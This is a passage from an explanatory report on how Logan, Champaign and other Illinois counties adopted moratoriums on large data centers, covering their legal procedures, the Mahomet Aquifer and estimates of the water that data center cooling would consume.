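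Opponents of the data center in Logan County may have had an easier option. Under the county's ordinance, any "person aggrieved" by the zoning officer's decision, or any board of the county, can appeal to the Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) within 30 days of written notice. An appeal pauses the matter until the ZBA decides, unless the officer certifies that waiting would endanger life or property. Green deemed Hut 8's applications complete on June 29. An appeal in July arguing that the moratorium was still in force might have given opponents a few more weeks.

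They would have been unlikely to win an appeal. They would have had to convince the ZBA that accepting an application was a decision they could appeal, and that it harmed them even though the county hadn't approved anything. If the ZBA had its usual five members, three would have had to vote to overturn Green. He was following the state's attorney's advice, and the ZBA would probably have wanted to follow it too. There is no report that anyone appealed.

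### Could the board have started again?

The county board could have fixed the problem by proposing the moratorium as a text amendment and sending it to the zoning board of appeals. Another vote by the county board alone would not have been enough. The new moratorium would have taken effect only after it passed, so it could not have covered the weeks since May 19.

The newspaper notice requirement makes the legal minimum a little over two weeks. Champaign County's planners expected to need at least eleven weeks, from a committee's authorization on February 5 to a final vote on April 23, according to Campo and Hall. Logan County might have finished by late July if the planning commission and the ZBA had moved quickly. For a rezoning, the county's ordinance also requires certified letters to nearby landowners at least 25 days before the hearing, but that rule would make little sense for an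 amendment covering the whole county.

Hut 8 would have filed its applications by then. The board could have tried to apply the moratorium to them, as Campo and Hall's draft for Champaign County did by putting pending projects on hold until the moratorium ended. Illinois courts sometimes protect a developer from a change in the rules if it has spent heavily, in good faith, on a project it had good reason to think the government would permit. Hut 8 would have had trouble making that argument because it had no assurance that the county would rezone its land.

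A recent Ohio decision gives some idea of how a court challenge might have gone. In October 2025, a developer submitted a draft plan to the village of Lordstown for a data center on land zoned for industry. Two weeks later the village banned data centers, and in January it replaced the ban with a moratorium. The Supreme Court of Ohio unanimously ruled that the village could stop reviewing the plan because the developer hadn't finished the steps required to apply for a permit, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026).

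Hut 8 was even further from a building permit than the Ohio developer, which had the right zoning. But the Ohio court also had to address its own 1941 decision ordering a city to issue a permit after the city changed its zoning without following its established process. The ruling for Lordstown is therefore little help to a local government that skips a required hearing, and an Illinois court would not have to follow it.

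The board would also have needed enough votes. The six members who passed the May moratorium could have passed a new one if the empty seat didn't count toward the majority. If it did, they would have needed one more vote, or three more if a nearby town had protested.

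## How did Champaign County and other Illinois governments adopt their pauses?

Champaign County adopted its pause by amending its zoning ordinance, which took about twelve weeks. The planning staff handled it like any other text amendment, giving it a case number (196-AT-26) and sending it through a public hearing and a committee before the county board voted. The county had used the same procedure a year earlier for a moratorium on storing carbon dioxide underground.

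### An earlier pause to protect the aquifer

Some companies want to capture carbon dioxide and inject it deep underground. Champaign County residents feared this could cause heavy metals such as uranium and nickel to leach into the Mahomet Aquifer. More than 60 people voiced such concerns on January 23, 2025, WAND reported. The county board voted unanimously that night for a twelve-month moratorium, according to Capitol City Now.

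The task force the county appointed to write permanent rules was still working when the board extended the twelve-month moratorium in December 2025. The extension ran for 180 days from its approval, but because the first moratorium still had about five weeks left, it added less than five months. By March 2026, John Hall, the county's zoning administrator, was recommending another six months, according to the Champaign County Board's *Environment and Land Use Committee Agenda* (2026). The ZBA scheduled a hearing on permanent rules for August 13, almost nineteen months after the original vote, according to a hearing notice from Champaign County (2026).

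Much of the wording of the data center moratorium comes from the carbon storage moratorium. The March draft puts it in a new section 5.6 of the zoning ordinance, but two subsections still have the carbon storage moratorium's numbers, 5.5.2 and 5.5.3. Someone noted in the margin of an earlier draft, attached to Campo and Hall's memo, that some of the wording came from a state moratorium on carbon pipelines.

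### The unnamed developers

Champaign County had received inquiries about large data centers but apparently no application. Hall said one company had made a serious proposal for land near Rising Road, west of the city of Champaign, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on “mystery” data centers* (2026). A speaker at the April board meeting said her husband, a farmer, had been told of another proposal, for 313 acres in Mahomet.

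Hall would not name the company unless it applied, though he said he had signed no non-disclosure agreement. Andrew Rehn, a member of the county's data center task force and climate policy director of the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network, confirmed that the task force did not know any names.

At least one other task force member seems to have known something about a project. Kevin Sage, president of the East Central Illinois Building and Construction Trades Council, emailed the ZBA on March 11 about "the proposed project". He said it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars over several phases and that the developer, whom he did not name, was not seeking a property tax abatement.

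These inquiries exposed a weakness in the county's existing rules. A data center needed a special use permit from the ZBA, so an appointed body could have approved a very large project without a vote of the elected county board. Rehn told WAND (2026) that the county had written its rules for small data centers, when it was much less concerned about water, energy and noise.

The planning staff had already started on new rules that would move the decision on large data centers to the county board and limit the use of groundwater for cooling. On February 5, the board's Environment and Land Use Committee postponed the proposal until June and recommended creating the task force to help develop the rules. It also authorized a hearing on the moratorium, which would keep the county from having to approve a large project in the meantime.

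Some committee members worried that a developer could apply before the moratorium took effect. Hall explained that the county normally judges a complete application under the rules in force when the developer files it. He suggested a special board meeting around April 10 to shorten the wait, but the board kept to its regular schedule.

### The hearing on March 19

Staff planned the Champaign County Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) hearing for March 12. The ZBA cancelled that meeting, according to its *Notice of Regular Meeting* (2026), and held the hearing on March 19.

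The change of hearing date might have been the best ground for challenging the moratorium. The state's 15-day notice rule required the county to publish the new date by March 4, but Campo and Hall's March 5 memo still gave the date as March 12. The county may have published a new notice in time and left the old date in the memo. Even if it didn't, Illinois courts have been fairly lenient about the quality of notice, and many residents found out about the hearing.

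IPM Newsroom reported that the ZBA heard from dozens of residents in favor of the moratorium, while the county's summary lists ten speakers, nine of whom supported it. One of them, John Marlin of Urbana, pointed out that the aquifer gets much of its local recharge from the Sangamon River, which had been far below its average level for most of the year, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County takes first step towards a one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Rehn told the ZBA that he wanted limits on what data centers could do but did not object to the centers themselves.

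The written comments were more evenly divided. Natalie Leavenworth, an Urbana resident, and Don Wauthier, a local engineer, both favored a pause or new rules (Leavenworth and Wauthier, 2026). Leavenworth wanted a careful review of water and power use before any permit was issued. Wauthier thought twelve months was too long and suggested six, arguing that companies would build only a limited number of data centers and the county could miss its chance to host one.

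Four construction unions opposed any moratorium. They wrote that a large data center would provide years of work and train hundreds of apprentices. Sage added that developers pay for the grid upgrades their projects need and that new cooling systems use much less water, or none. He wanted the county to set reasonable standards without stopping development first.

The ZBA recommended the moratorium 4–0, with two members absent. One of them, Brian Andersen, is the business manager of a local electrical workers' union. He emailed his colleagues that afternoon, urging them to delay the moratorium until the task force finished its work, which he expected to take several months. But by Hall's account of the usual practice, a developer who applied during those months could have asked the county to use the old rules.

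### Groundwater findings

Champaign County checks zoning amendments against its Land Resource Management Plan, a set of goals and policies that the board adopted in 2010. The ZBA found the moratorium "necessary to achieve" the plan's goal for natural resources. Campo and Hall based that finding on four groundwater policies:

- The county will not approve certain development that uses its own wells unless it is reasonably sure there is enough water and that no existing well will suffer. This policy covers "discretionary" development, which the county is free to refuse.
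- It will encourage regional cooperation to protect the Mahomet Aquifer.
- As far as feasible, it will try to keep withdrawals within what the aquifer can sustain over the long term, including in a drought.
- It will work to prevent discretionary development from pumping so much that it disrupts the natural flow of groundwater into streams and other surface water.

The staff gave little reasoning for the moratorium. Under each policy, they repeated the same sentence, which said that the moratorium would apply while the board worked on new rules. They did not estimate how much water a data center would use. Their reasoning was probably enough for a temporary pause meant to allow time to find that out, but it would be a weak basis for permanent limits.

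### What the moratorium covers

The moratorium applies to data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area. An average data center has between 20,000 and 100,000 square feet, according to CU-CitizenAccess, so the threshold would cover most commercial projects. The University of Illinois' National Petascale Computing Facility, which houses a data center, has about 88,000 square feet. Three small data centers in Champaign and Rantoul have no more than 2,000 square feet each, and new ones of that size could still go ahead.

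The staff's draft of the permanent rules would also have covered any data center of 10 megawatts or more, but the moratorium has no power threshold. A developer could in theory fit enough AI servers into less than 10,000 square feet to use more than 10 megawatts, though a developer considering a 300-acre site seems unlikely to do this.

The moratorium covers only unincorporated land, and existing large data centers may keep running, according to Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers*. A city or village could still approve a new large data center inside its boundaries. The moratorium might therefore not have applied to the 313-acre proposal that the farmer's wife described if the land was inside the village of Mahomet.

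The county cannot approve new projects until the moratorium expires, 365 days after it took effect, or the board ends it early. The county would hold any pending project "in abeyance" for the same period, neither approving nor rejecting it. It isn't clear which rules would apply to such a project afterward. Hall's usual practice would favor the old rules, so a developer who had filed a complete application in March might have waited a year and then claimed the right to a decision under them. No developer seems to have applied, so the county has not had to decide which rules apply.

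The ordinance lists only one research subject for the pause, the effect of large data centers on "the quality and safety of groundwater resources". Residents were at least as worried about electricity, and many also mentioned noise and farmland. The broader debate doesn't invalidate the moratorium, but a developer could complain if the county spent most of the year on something other than water.

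### Twelve months, nine months, twelve months

On April 9, the Environment and Land Use Committee took up the ZBA's recommendation. Sage, who had earlier asked the county to reject the moratorium outright, now wanted it cut to six months, and Emily Rodriguez, who chairs the data center task force, moved to do that. She saw six months as a point to check on progress, and said that any data center relying on the Mahomet Aquifer would be "DOA". Nobody seconded her motion.

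Hall told the committee that the permanent rules would take at least eight months under the county's normal procedure. They had to go from the task force to the committee, then to the ZBA, back to the committee and finally to the county board. He warned that if the county rushed cities and villages, they might file protests, which would make the rules harder to pass.

John Farney then proposed nine months. He wanted the tax revenue a data center could bring and did not want the county to keep postponing a decision. The committee agreed, 4–1, according to the Champaign County Board's *Environment and Land Use Committee Minutes* (2026). Aaron Esry, who voted no, preferred to keep twelve months and end the moratorium early if the rules were ready. Nine months gave the staff only one month more than Hall's minimum, and the carbon storage rules were already far behind schedule.

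The full board met two weeks later, on April 23, in front of more than 100 people. The chair, Jennifer Locke, moved the moratorium vote up to right after public comments. The board extended the comment period beyond its usual hour.

The Champaign County Board's *Resume of Minutes of Regular Meeting of the County Board* (2026) lists 24 speakers in all, although news reports said that dozens of people spoke for the moratorium. Twenty-two of the speakers talked about data centers. Three union leaders supported a nine-month moratorium, and the other 19 opposed data centers, asked for twelve months, or did both.

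Supporters of the longer pause gave several reasons. Rehn said the legislature might soon pass rules for data centers, and the county should know them before it finished its own. Amy Young of Urbana called a year of study "our legal insurance policy" because a rushed ordinance could lead to lawsuits. Another speaker told the board that a project as good as its backers claimed would still be good in twelve months.

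Rehn also argued that the extra three months would do no harm if the county finished early, because the moratorium would end when the new ordinance passed. The moratorium would not end automatically, but the board could repeal it in the same vote, as Hall had explained on April 9.

The union leaders argued that nine months gave the county enough time to protect residents without driving developers away. Krissy Webber of the roofers' union said that at some point "more time doesn't mean better policy". Some residents had dismissed construction jobs as temporary, and Sage replied that every job in his trade was temporary and that he had "never been on a permanent job".

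Neither side had much evidence about the three months in dispute. Nobody seems to have shown that a particular company would wait nine months but not twelve. Hall's schedule was the most concrete information the board had, and Rodriguez relied on it. She had asked for six months on April 9 but now proposed twelve, mainly because the staff could not do the work in nine.

### How the board voted

The Champaign County Board passed its moratorium unanimously, as CU-CitizenAccess reported and the minutes confirm. The board first voted 12–3 to lengthen the moratorium from nine months to twelve, with Farney, Cagle and Wiggs against. Then all 15 members present, including those three, voted for the moratorium. Illinois Times reported that it passed 11–3, which may be a mistaken reference to the first vote, although the count is still off by one.

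Seven of the board's 22 members were absent, which mattered because the moratorium needed a majority of the whole board, or 12 votes. If the three members who preferred nine months had voted against the final motion, it would have passed with exactly 12.

No protest was reported. A valid one would have raised the requirement to three-quarters, or 17 votes, so the moratorium could not have passed that night with only 15 members present.

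The Champaign County board approved a 12-month moratorium to allow time to study groundwater. Later in the meeting, a scientist from the Illinois State Geological Survey presented the results of a project to map the Mahomet Aquifer. Prairie Rivers Network's *Champaign County Approves 12-Month Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) praised the board for refusing to be rushed. The group said it would keep working to protect residents from higher electricity bills and the aquifer from heavy pumping.

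### Logan and Champaign compared

Logan County's twelve-month moratorium began in a county board committee on May 13 and passed six days later. The comparison below uses Champaign County records and, for Logan County, accounts in Lincoln Daily News and Illinois Times.

| Step | Champaign County | Logan County |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Planning staff's written draft, January 29 | Zoning committee's 90-day proposal, May 13 |
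| Legal help | State's attorney's office helped with the draft | Supporters should have checked with the state's attorney first, Nelson said |
| Form | Text amendment to the zoning ordinance | Motion of the county board |
| Notice | Newspaper notice and notice to cities and villages, as part of the hearing procedure | Meeting agenda, which the county must post 48 hours ahead |
| ZBA | Hearing on March 19, then a 4–0 recommendation | No hearing and no recommendation |
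| Review after the ZBA | Committee cut twelve months to nine, April 9 | None |
| Change at the final meeting | Nine months to twelve, 12–3 | 90 days to twelve months, 6–4 |
| Final vote | 15–0, April 23 | 6–3, May 19 |
| Developer's position | Inquiries, but no known application | Hut 8 was waiting to apply |
| Legal challenge | None reported | Hut 8 threatened legal action, June 16 |

The Champaign and Logan county boards both lengthened their moratoriums on the night they passed them. Champaign County's board only restored the length that the public and the Zoning Board of Appeals had already considered at the March hearing. Logan County's board quadrupled its pause, to applause, without a hearing on either version.

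Champaign County's slower procedure also led to a clearer text. The first moratorium motion that Logan County took up, in February, did not define a data center until Michael DeRoss proposed a definition from state law during the meeting. As Lincoln Daily News reported it, the definition had no minimum size, so it might have covered a small business's server room.

However, the slower procedure risked letting developers apply before the moratorium took effect. In Champaign County, they had eleven weeks to do so after the committee's February meeting. Hut 8 had already prepared an application once and could probably have filed again in Logan County within that time. Waiting was less risky for Champaign County, partly because its developers were further from applying.

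### Other counties

Morgan County, west of Springfield, adopted a six-month moratorium on April 27 at a hastily called meeting. Commissioner Michael Woods had asked for twelve months. State's Attorney Gray Noll shortened the moratorium to make it more legally acceptable, according to Scott (2026), in *Data Centers Proposals to get 6 month Review*.

Noll worried about the length of the pause, while Hauge objected to Logan County's procedure. A judge may find a shorter moratorium more reasonable, but the River Forest case showed that a shorter length doesn't make up for a missing hearing.

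WLDS's *Morgan County data center moratorium end drawing near* (2026) reports that Morgan County lacks traditional countywide zoning, so the county may not have had a zoning procedure to follow. That could weaken its legal position. If the county has never used its power to zone, a developer could ask what other power lets it refuse an application. No company had a formal proposal before the county in September, so developers had little reason to raise the question.

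On October 26, the commissioners unanimously extended the moratorium for another six months, according to WLDS's *Six Month Moratorium Extension for Data Centers* (2026). They wanted to hold public meetings, bring in experts and see what the legislature did in November. Together, the two pauses will last as long as the one Woods originally wanted.

Macon County, which borders Logan County, sent its proposed moratorium to its ZBA. The county's website lists a 2026 ordinance for a six-month pause on data center applications, but in early June the ZBA recommended a full year, according to a board member's Facebook post that WAND (2026) reported. A county board committee was due to discuss it on June 25.

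Residents were still commenting on a possible data center ordinance at the board's July 9 meeting, according to WAND's *Macon County residents speak on potential data center ordinance*. There doesn't seem to be any report of a final vote on the moratorium, so the ordinance on the website may be only a proposal. If the board did pass the ordinance after the ZBA's review, Macon County would have avoided Logan County's main mistake.

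Woodford County, north of Logan, passed a moratorium in August while neighboring Tazewell County was working on an ordinance (Ponpa, 2026, *Tazewell County revisits data center ordinance; Woodford County passes moratorium*).

### Cities and villages

Several people in Champaign County had in mind the example of Aurora, a large city west of Chicago whose council passed a 180-day moratorium in September 2025. The city had been zoning data centers as warehouses, and residents were complaining about noise and emissions. Aurora said it had five data centers and five more in development, according to *Illinois Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such moratoriums.

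Aurora's moratorium covered new warehouses and data centers but exempted projects whose developers had already applied for zoning approval. Champaign County chose to hold pending projects. Aurora's approach gives developers fewer grounds to sue, but it would have done little for a county trying to stop a project already under review.

Aurora extended its pause by 30 days and approved permanent rules in March 2026, six months after the pause began. A data center there now needs a public hearing, the council's approval, and plans for water, energy and sound. Aurora's mayor and sustainability director later described the process to Champaign County's task force, according to minutes from Champaign County Board (2026).

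Aurora's schedule somewhat supports the unions' view that a government can write good rules in less than a year. But Aurora's government is much larger than Champaign County's and has more experience with data centers. It also has home rule, which gives it more freedom to choose its own procedure.

In January 2026, the board of Godfrey, a village near St. Louis, took a faster route by voting 6–0 for a resolution telling staff not to accept or process data center applications for up to 180 days. The measure resembles Park Ridge's resolution on gas station permits, which an appellate court found void. Godfrey is too small to have home rule automatically, so unless its voters have chosen it, the resolution could be challenged on the same grounds.

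In Collinsville, also near St. Louis, the planning commission recommended a twelve-month moratorium in December 2025. The city council had not taken it up by late April, and the commission had turned to discussing permanent rules.

None of these other pauses seems to have led to a lawsuit. That doesn't prove they are valid, because a company has little reason to sue over a moratorium where it has no project. Hut 8 had a site and a deadline with Ameren, and it objected to Logan County's moratorium within a month.

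## What is the Mahomet Aquifer, and how much water could a data center take?

Champaign County paused data centers to study its groundwater, which comes mainly from the Mahomet Aquifer. An aquifer is a layer of sand, gravel or porous rock that holds enough water to supply wells.

Before the Ice Age, a river system cut a deep valley into the bedrock of central Illinois. Glacial meltwater filled much of the valley with sand and gravel, and later glaciers buried it under till, a dense mix of clay, sand and stones. In *Meeting East-Central Illinois Water Needs to 2050*, Roadcap, Knapp and colleagues (2011) put the deepest parts of the valley more than 500 feet below today's land surface. They worked for the state's water and geological surveys, and the state still relies on their main conclusions.

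The aquifer lies under about 3,940 square miles in parts of 14 counties, including Logan and Champaign. Its thickness varies a lot. Between Rantoul and the city of Champaign, the sand thins from 182 feet at one observation well to 27 feet at another. In the east, thick till over the sand keeps the water under pressure, so water in a well rises above the top of the aquifer. Near the Illinois River in the west, the sand has no such cover, so rain soaks straight in.

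Scientists are still working out where the aquifer's edges are. The mapping project presented to the Champaign County Board in April used electromagnetic equipment along almost 2,000 miles of flight lines. Gilkie, Keefer and colleagues (2026), in *Geophysical Mapping of the Mahomet Aquifer using Airborne Electromagnetic Method*, concluded that the federal boundary significantly underestimates the aquifer's extent. They also found buried channels of sand and gravel that might supply more water or let water seep down from above.

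### Who uses the water

The aquifer provides drinking water to about 800,000 people, according to the Illinois State Water Survey's *East Central Illinois*. A state task force put the number at more than 500,000 and total use at about 220 million gallons a day (Frank-Feinen, Gleason and colleagues, *Mahomet Aquifer Protection Task Force*, 2018).

Most of that water goes to crops. Farmers in sandy Mason and Tazewell counties run more than 2,300 irrigation systems. They pump about 50 billion gallons in an average year, or 137 million gallons a day, according to Field Advisor (2024). In 2012, a drought year, they pumped nearly twice as much.

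In March 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designated part of the aquifer system a sole source aquifer, as Champaign, Urbana, several other communities and the University of Illinois had requested. To qualify, an aquifer must supply at least half the drinking water in its service area, and people there must have no affordable replacement if it becomes contaminated.

The designation lets EPA check whether projects that receive federal financial assistance could contaminate the aquifer. It does not limit pumping, and a privately financed data center would not need EPA's review. In its *Support Document for the Proposed Designation of the Mahomet Aquifer System* (2015), EPA called this "limited federal protection" and advised against treating the designation as the deciding factor in land-use decisions.

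### How much the aquifer can supply

Estimates of the possible supply are much higher than current use. Visocky and Schicht (1969), in *Groundwater Resources of the Buried Mahomet Bedrock Valley*, calculated that wells might capture 445 million gallons a day. An older Illinois State Water Survey web page, *Mahomet Aquifer*, gives a sustained yield of more than 400 million. Roadcap and colleagues estimated with a computer model that the supply available in 2050 would be 2.3 times the demand they expected, which works out to a supply of about 610 million gallons a day.

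None of these numbers is a safe limit for pumping, because they include water that would otherwise flow from the aquifer into rivers. Pumping all of it would leave those rivers much lower in dry weather. Much of the supply is in the sandy west, where some dunes take in about 20 inches of water a year. In parts of the east, less than a quarter of an inch gets through the till.

As wells lower the water level, more water seeps down from above and less flows out to streams. Roadcap and colleagues calculated that wells in the Champaign region drew 29 million more gallons a day in 2005 than in 1930. About 13 million of that was extra recharge, or water seeping in from the surface. Another 10 million would otherwise have reached rivers, and about 3 million came up from the bedrock. Only about 3 million came out of storage, the part that depletes the aquifer.

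Ana Barros, who heads the university's civil and environmental engineering department, is more worried. She called the aquifer small and isolated and said it "may not be renewable", according to IPM Newsroom's *What happens if new data centers come to C-U?*. She is right that it depends on local rain and rivers. But chemical tests cited by Roadcap and colleagues found little or no water more than 11,000 years old under Champaign County, which suggests the aquifer has been slowly refilling there since the glaciers left.

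Some of the aquifer's new water comes from the Sangamon River, as John Marlin told the zoning board of appeals in March. In June 2003, a storm raised the river in Piatt County by about 4 feet, and the aquifer's water level nearby rose by more than 3 feet. During the 1988 drought, Decatur pumped groundwater into the dry riverbed to send it to the city's reservoir, but all of it soaked into the ground on the way.

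Marlin's worry about a low river also has some support. Near Monticello, about three-quarters of the river water that entered the ground over roughly a year did so during storms, so a year with few storms probably means less recharge. The water level in an observation well near Champaign also fell 5 to 10 feet after each of five dry periods between 1953 and 2000, although Roadcap and colleagues could not say why. Deep aquifers like the Mahomet react to drought more slowly than shallow ones but take longer to recover, according to Capitol News Illinois.

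The forecasts behind the 2050 estimate have not been fully accurate. Daniel Abrams, who models groundwater for the Water Survey, said that irrigation had grown faster than projected and other uses more slowly, according to the Prairie Research Institute. The growth matters more in the east, where the till slows recharge. For this reason, Allan Jones, another Water Survey scientist, said the eastern Mahomet needs close monitoring, the University of Illinois reported.

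### Is the Latham site over the aquifer?

Nobody seems to have published a clear answer on whether Hut 8's site is over the Mahomet Aquifer. The aquifer's main channel crosses northern Logan County, and a smaller channel joins it from DeWitt County to the east. The site is in southeastern Logan County, according to Illinois Times, so it may be near the aquifer's edge or outside it.

Roadcap and colleagues judged that northern Logan County could probably support a very large group of wells. They modeled the well for a proposed ethanol plant there, and it did not lower the water level by more than 5 feet anywhere they could map. They said there was not enough information to predict the effects of new wells in the eastern part of the county.

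If the site is outside the aquifer, its wells would have to use smaller deposits of sand and gravel, which typically yield less than 100 gallons a minute and are more vulnerable to drought, according to the EPA. A data center that relied on them could be worse for its neighbors than one in the middle of the Mahomet Aquifer.

### Depletion, failing wells and contamination

The slogan "Protect Our Water", which appears on signs in Champaign County, can refer to quite different problems. One is that the region could run out of water, which looks unlikely for now. The Illinois State Water Survey does not consider any current user of the aquifer "at risk" of a shortage up to 2050. But its original forecasts covered new ethanol plants, not large data centers, and it warns that additional high-capacity wells could still do unacceptable harm to private wells or small streams.

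A well can fail even when the region has plenty of water. Pumping lowers the water level most near the well, creating a funnel shape called a cone of depression. The one at Champaign-Urbana is about 100 feet deep. The Mahomet sand beneath it is still full because the drop has only reduced the pressure. But the Glasford, a shallower aquifer that some private wells depend on, has partly drained around the city's wells.

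Decatur's emergency wells in DeWitt and Piatt counties show how pumping can affect neighbors. The city ran both sets of wells for 84 days in 1999 and 2000. The DeWitt wells pumped 6.5 million gallons a day and lowered the water level by 31 feet. According to Roadcap and colleagues, Decatur's pumping over the years affected as many as 17 private wells, whose owners had to lower their pumps or get new wells.

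Contamination is a separate danger, and it was the main fear behind the state's ban on storing carbon dioxide under the aquifer. A data center could spill antifreeze from its cooling system or diesel from its backup generators. The thick till in the east would slow a spill on its way down to the Mahomet sand, but shallow wells would have less protection.

Heavy pumping might also worsen water quality. Some wells in the aquifer contain natural arsenic near or above drinking-water limits, and the Illinois State Water Survey has called for modeling of how large withdrawals could move it.

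### How data centers get rid of heat

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data center has to remove continuously. Large sites have two common ways to do this.

Evaporative cooling usually relies on cooling towers, where some of the warm water from the building evaporates and carries heat into the air. About 80 percent of the water supplied to a tower evaporates and the rest goes down the drain, according to Manner (2026), in *Data Center Task Force Meeting*. Rick Manner runs the sanitary district that treats wastewater for Champaign and Urbana.

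Closed-loop cooling circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes. It often depends on chillers, which Manner compared to extra-large air conditioners, to release heat into the outside air without evaporating water. The liquid is typically half water and half antifreeze, and on most days the system needs almost no new water.

Chillers need more electricity. Cooling takes 10 to 40 percent of a data center's power, depending on its design, according to *New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (2026) from NGWA, a groundwater industry trade association. That range covers many kinds of cooling, so it does not show exactly how much a closed loop adds. Each additional 10 percent of a 500-megawatt supply is 50 megawatts, roughly what 40,000 average homes use. Hut 8's project web page gives no figure for its cooling system's power use.

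Manner considers cooling towers the "greener" choice in Illinois because of the electricity. He thinks the best option is to supply them with treated wastewater, which he said would cut their use of new water by 80 percent. His district treats about 7 billion gallons a year, enough for several large data centers, but someone would have to pay for a pipeline.

Reusing wastewater would also take water away from streams. In a drought, most of the flow in the upper Salt Fork and Kaskaskia rivers comes from the two Champaign-Urbana treatment plants, according to Roadcap and colleagues. A data center that evaporated this wastewater would spare the aquifer but could leave the rivers very low.

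A data center could also use the aquifer for cooling without using up its water. The system would pump groundwater past the data center to absorb heat, then return it underground for later use. Three Illinois researchers have proposed this, according to NGWA. The Illinois News Bureau reports that under ideal conditions it would also reduce the electricity needed for cooling, but neither Hut 8 nor Champaign County seems to have proposed it.

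"Closed loop" can be a misleading label, because a building may have several loops. According to the Champaign County Board's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026), Johanna Smith of the Alliance for Water Efficiency told the county's task force that one part of a data center may use air cooling while another uses a different method. A data center could therefore have sealed pipes around its servers and still send the heat to an outdoor cooling tower. Smith said a data center's water use depends on its capacity, its cooling technology, and the local temperature and humidity.

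People can also easily confuse water that moves through a building with water that the building uses up. IPM Newsroom reported that the university's supercomputing center in Champaign has "consumed" as much as 5,000 gallons a minute, but the same article explains that the water recirculates. If the center used up that much all day, it would take 7.2 million gallons, about a third of what Champaign and Urbana pump.

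### Water usage effectiveness

The usual way to compare data centers' water use is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a data center consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. A lower number is better. Champaign County's draft rules would limit WUE.

At full load, Hut 8's 500-megawatt data center would use 12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. With a WUE of 0.2, it would consume 2.4 million liters of water a day, or about 634,000 gallons. This estimate is slightly too high if the 500 megawatts include power for cooling, because WUE counts only the computing equipment's electricity.

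Illinois data centers do not publicly report their water use, so the best available estimate for evaporative cooling comes from physics. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing the heat from one kilowatt-hour of computing takes about 1.5 liters. This gives a water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.5. A real data center might use less water per kilowatt-hour in winter, when cold air does some of the cooling, or more if its other equipment adds much heat.

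At that rate, a 500-megawatt data center would evaporate 18 million liters a day, or about 4.8 million gallons. It would have to draw about 5.9 million gallons a day, because a fifth of the water is discharged as wastewater.

The table compares these amounts, and the local water use that Hut 8 expects, with other demands. The Champaign and Urbana figure is more than ten years old, and the Logan County figure is a 2050 forecast by the consultants who worked with Roadcap and colleagues.

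| | Hut 8's estimate of local use | WUE of 0.2 | Evaporative cooling, WUE of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallons consumed per day | 9,000 | 634,000 | 4.8 million |
| Compared with Champaign-Urbana's pumping (22 million) | 0.04% | 3% | 22% |
| Compared with all water use forecast for Logan County (9.6 million) | 0.1% | 7% | 50% |
| Compared with all pumping from the aquifer (220 million) | 0.004% | 0.3% | 2% |

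Even the evaporative data center would add little to total pumping from the aquifer. Farmers' water use in the sandy western counties already varies by far more than that from year to year. But the addition would be large locally, because it would consume half as much water as the rest of Logan County.

In Champaign, the water level near the city's wells has historically fallen about 3 feet for each additional million gallons pumped per day. At that rate, an evaporative data center of this size might lower it by about 18 feet, although the effect of extra pumping has weakened in recent decades. At a WUE of 0.2, the drop would be about 2 feet, within the aquifer's normal seasonal change.

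Manner's forecast for Champaign County was much lower. He expected one to four small or mid-sized data centers to use between 300,000 and 1 million gallons a day, and thought the county would still take less from the aquifer than it did in the 1990s. But another estimate in the same presentation works out to as much as 2.5 million gallons a day for a single mid-sized data center, so his numbers are only a rough guide.

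Manner also said he was talking about data centers covering tens of acres, not hundreds, and listed "mega-scale" ones as an improbable threat to the aquifer. But acreage is a poor guide to water use. Hut 8 says its planned data center would have a footprint of only 50 acres, yet with evaporative cooling it could use several times as much water as Manner expected from the data centers he described.

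### Hut 8's claim and the neighbors' fears

Hut 8 has promised to truck in its cooling water. It says the system would consume no water from day to day and would not draw on local wells or the Mahomet Aquifer. At the February open house, the company said it would work with industrial water providers, Lincoln Daily News reported.

The claim is plausible if the system really is closed. Hut 8 has not published how much water it would take to fill the pipes. Suppose, only for illustration, that it took a million gallons. A large tanker truck carries about 6,000 gallons, so filling the pipes would take about 170 truckloads. If the water lasted four years, the shortest time Hut 8 expects, average use would be less than 700 gallons a day.

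Trucks could not realistically supply an evaporative system, which would need nearly 1,000 truckloads of water a day. Even a WUE of 0.2 would require more than 100. If Hut 8's data center regularly used much more cooling water than the company promised, it would need a pipeline or large wells, which neighbors would probably notice.

The estimate of 9,000 gallons a day for other local uses also seems believable. Hut 8 expects about 50 employees on site at a time, so with three shifts the estimate allows about 60 gallons per person per day, which is generous for an office. The 9,000 gallons average about 6 gallons a minute. A single irrigation system on sandy soil in the western part of the aquifer uses about 15 times as much water over a year.

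Opponents have said the data center could threaten nearby wells, according to Illinois Times. This looks unlikely if Hut 8 keeps its promises. Pumping 6 gallons a minute might affect a very weak well right beside the site, but probably not a well two miles away, such as the resident's well that had already run dry once.

If the data center used evaporative cooling and local wells, the neighbors would have good reason to worry. It would need about 4,100 gallons a minute, almost as much as Decatur pumped from its DeWitt County wells when it lowered the water level there by 31 feet. Decatur stopped after 84 days, while a data center would pump all year. If the site is outside the Mahomet Aquifer, Hut 8 would need more than 40 of the smaller wells that EPA describes, which seems impractical.

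A rezoning alone would not require Hut 8 to build the cooling system it describes, and a later owner might prefer a cheaper one.

Hut 8 has also left some smaller questions open. Water from outside Logan County could come from the Mahomet Aquifer, which lies under 13 other counties, although filling the cooling system once would have little effect on the aquifer. The company says licensed contractors would remove the cooling liquid when it needed replacing, but it does not say whether the liquid would contain antifreeze, which would make a leak more serious. An on-site septic system would handle ordinary wastewater and might be more likely to cause contamination than the cooling pipes.

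### Water used at power plants

A data center that uses almost no water on its own site can still cause large water use elsewhere, because many power plants evaporate water for cooling. Witnesses made this point to Illinois lawmakers in April, according to *Lawmakers Examine Data Center Water Use, Transparency Gaps at House Executive Committee* (2026), published by ISACo, a state association of counties. Researchers call the water used elsewhere indirect water use, and water usage effectiveness (WUE) does not count it.

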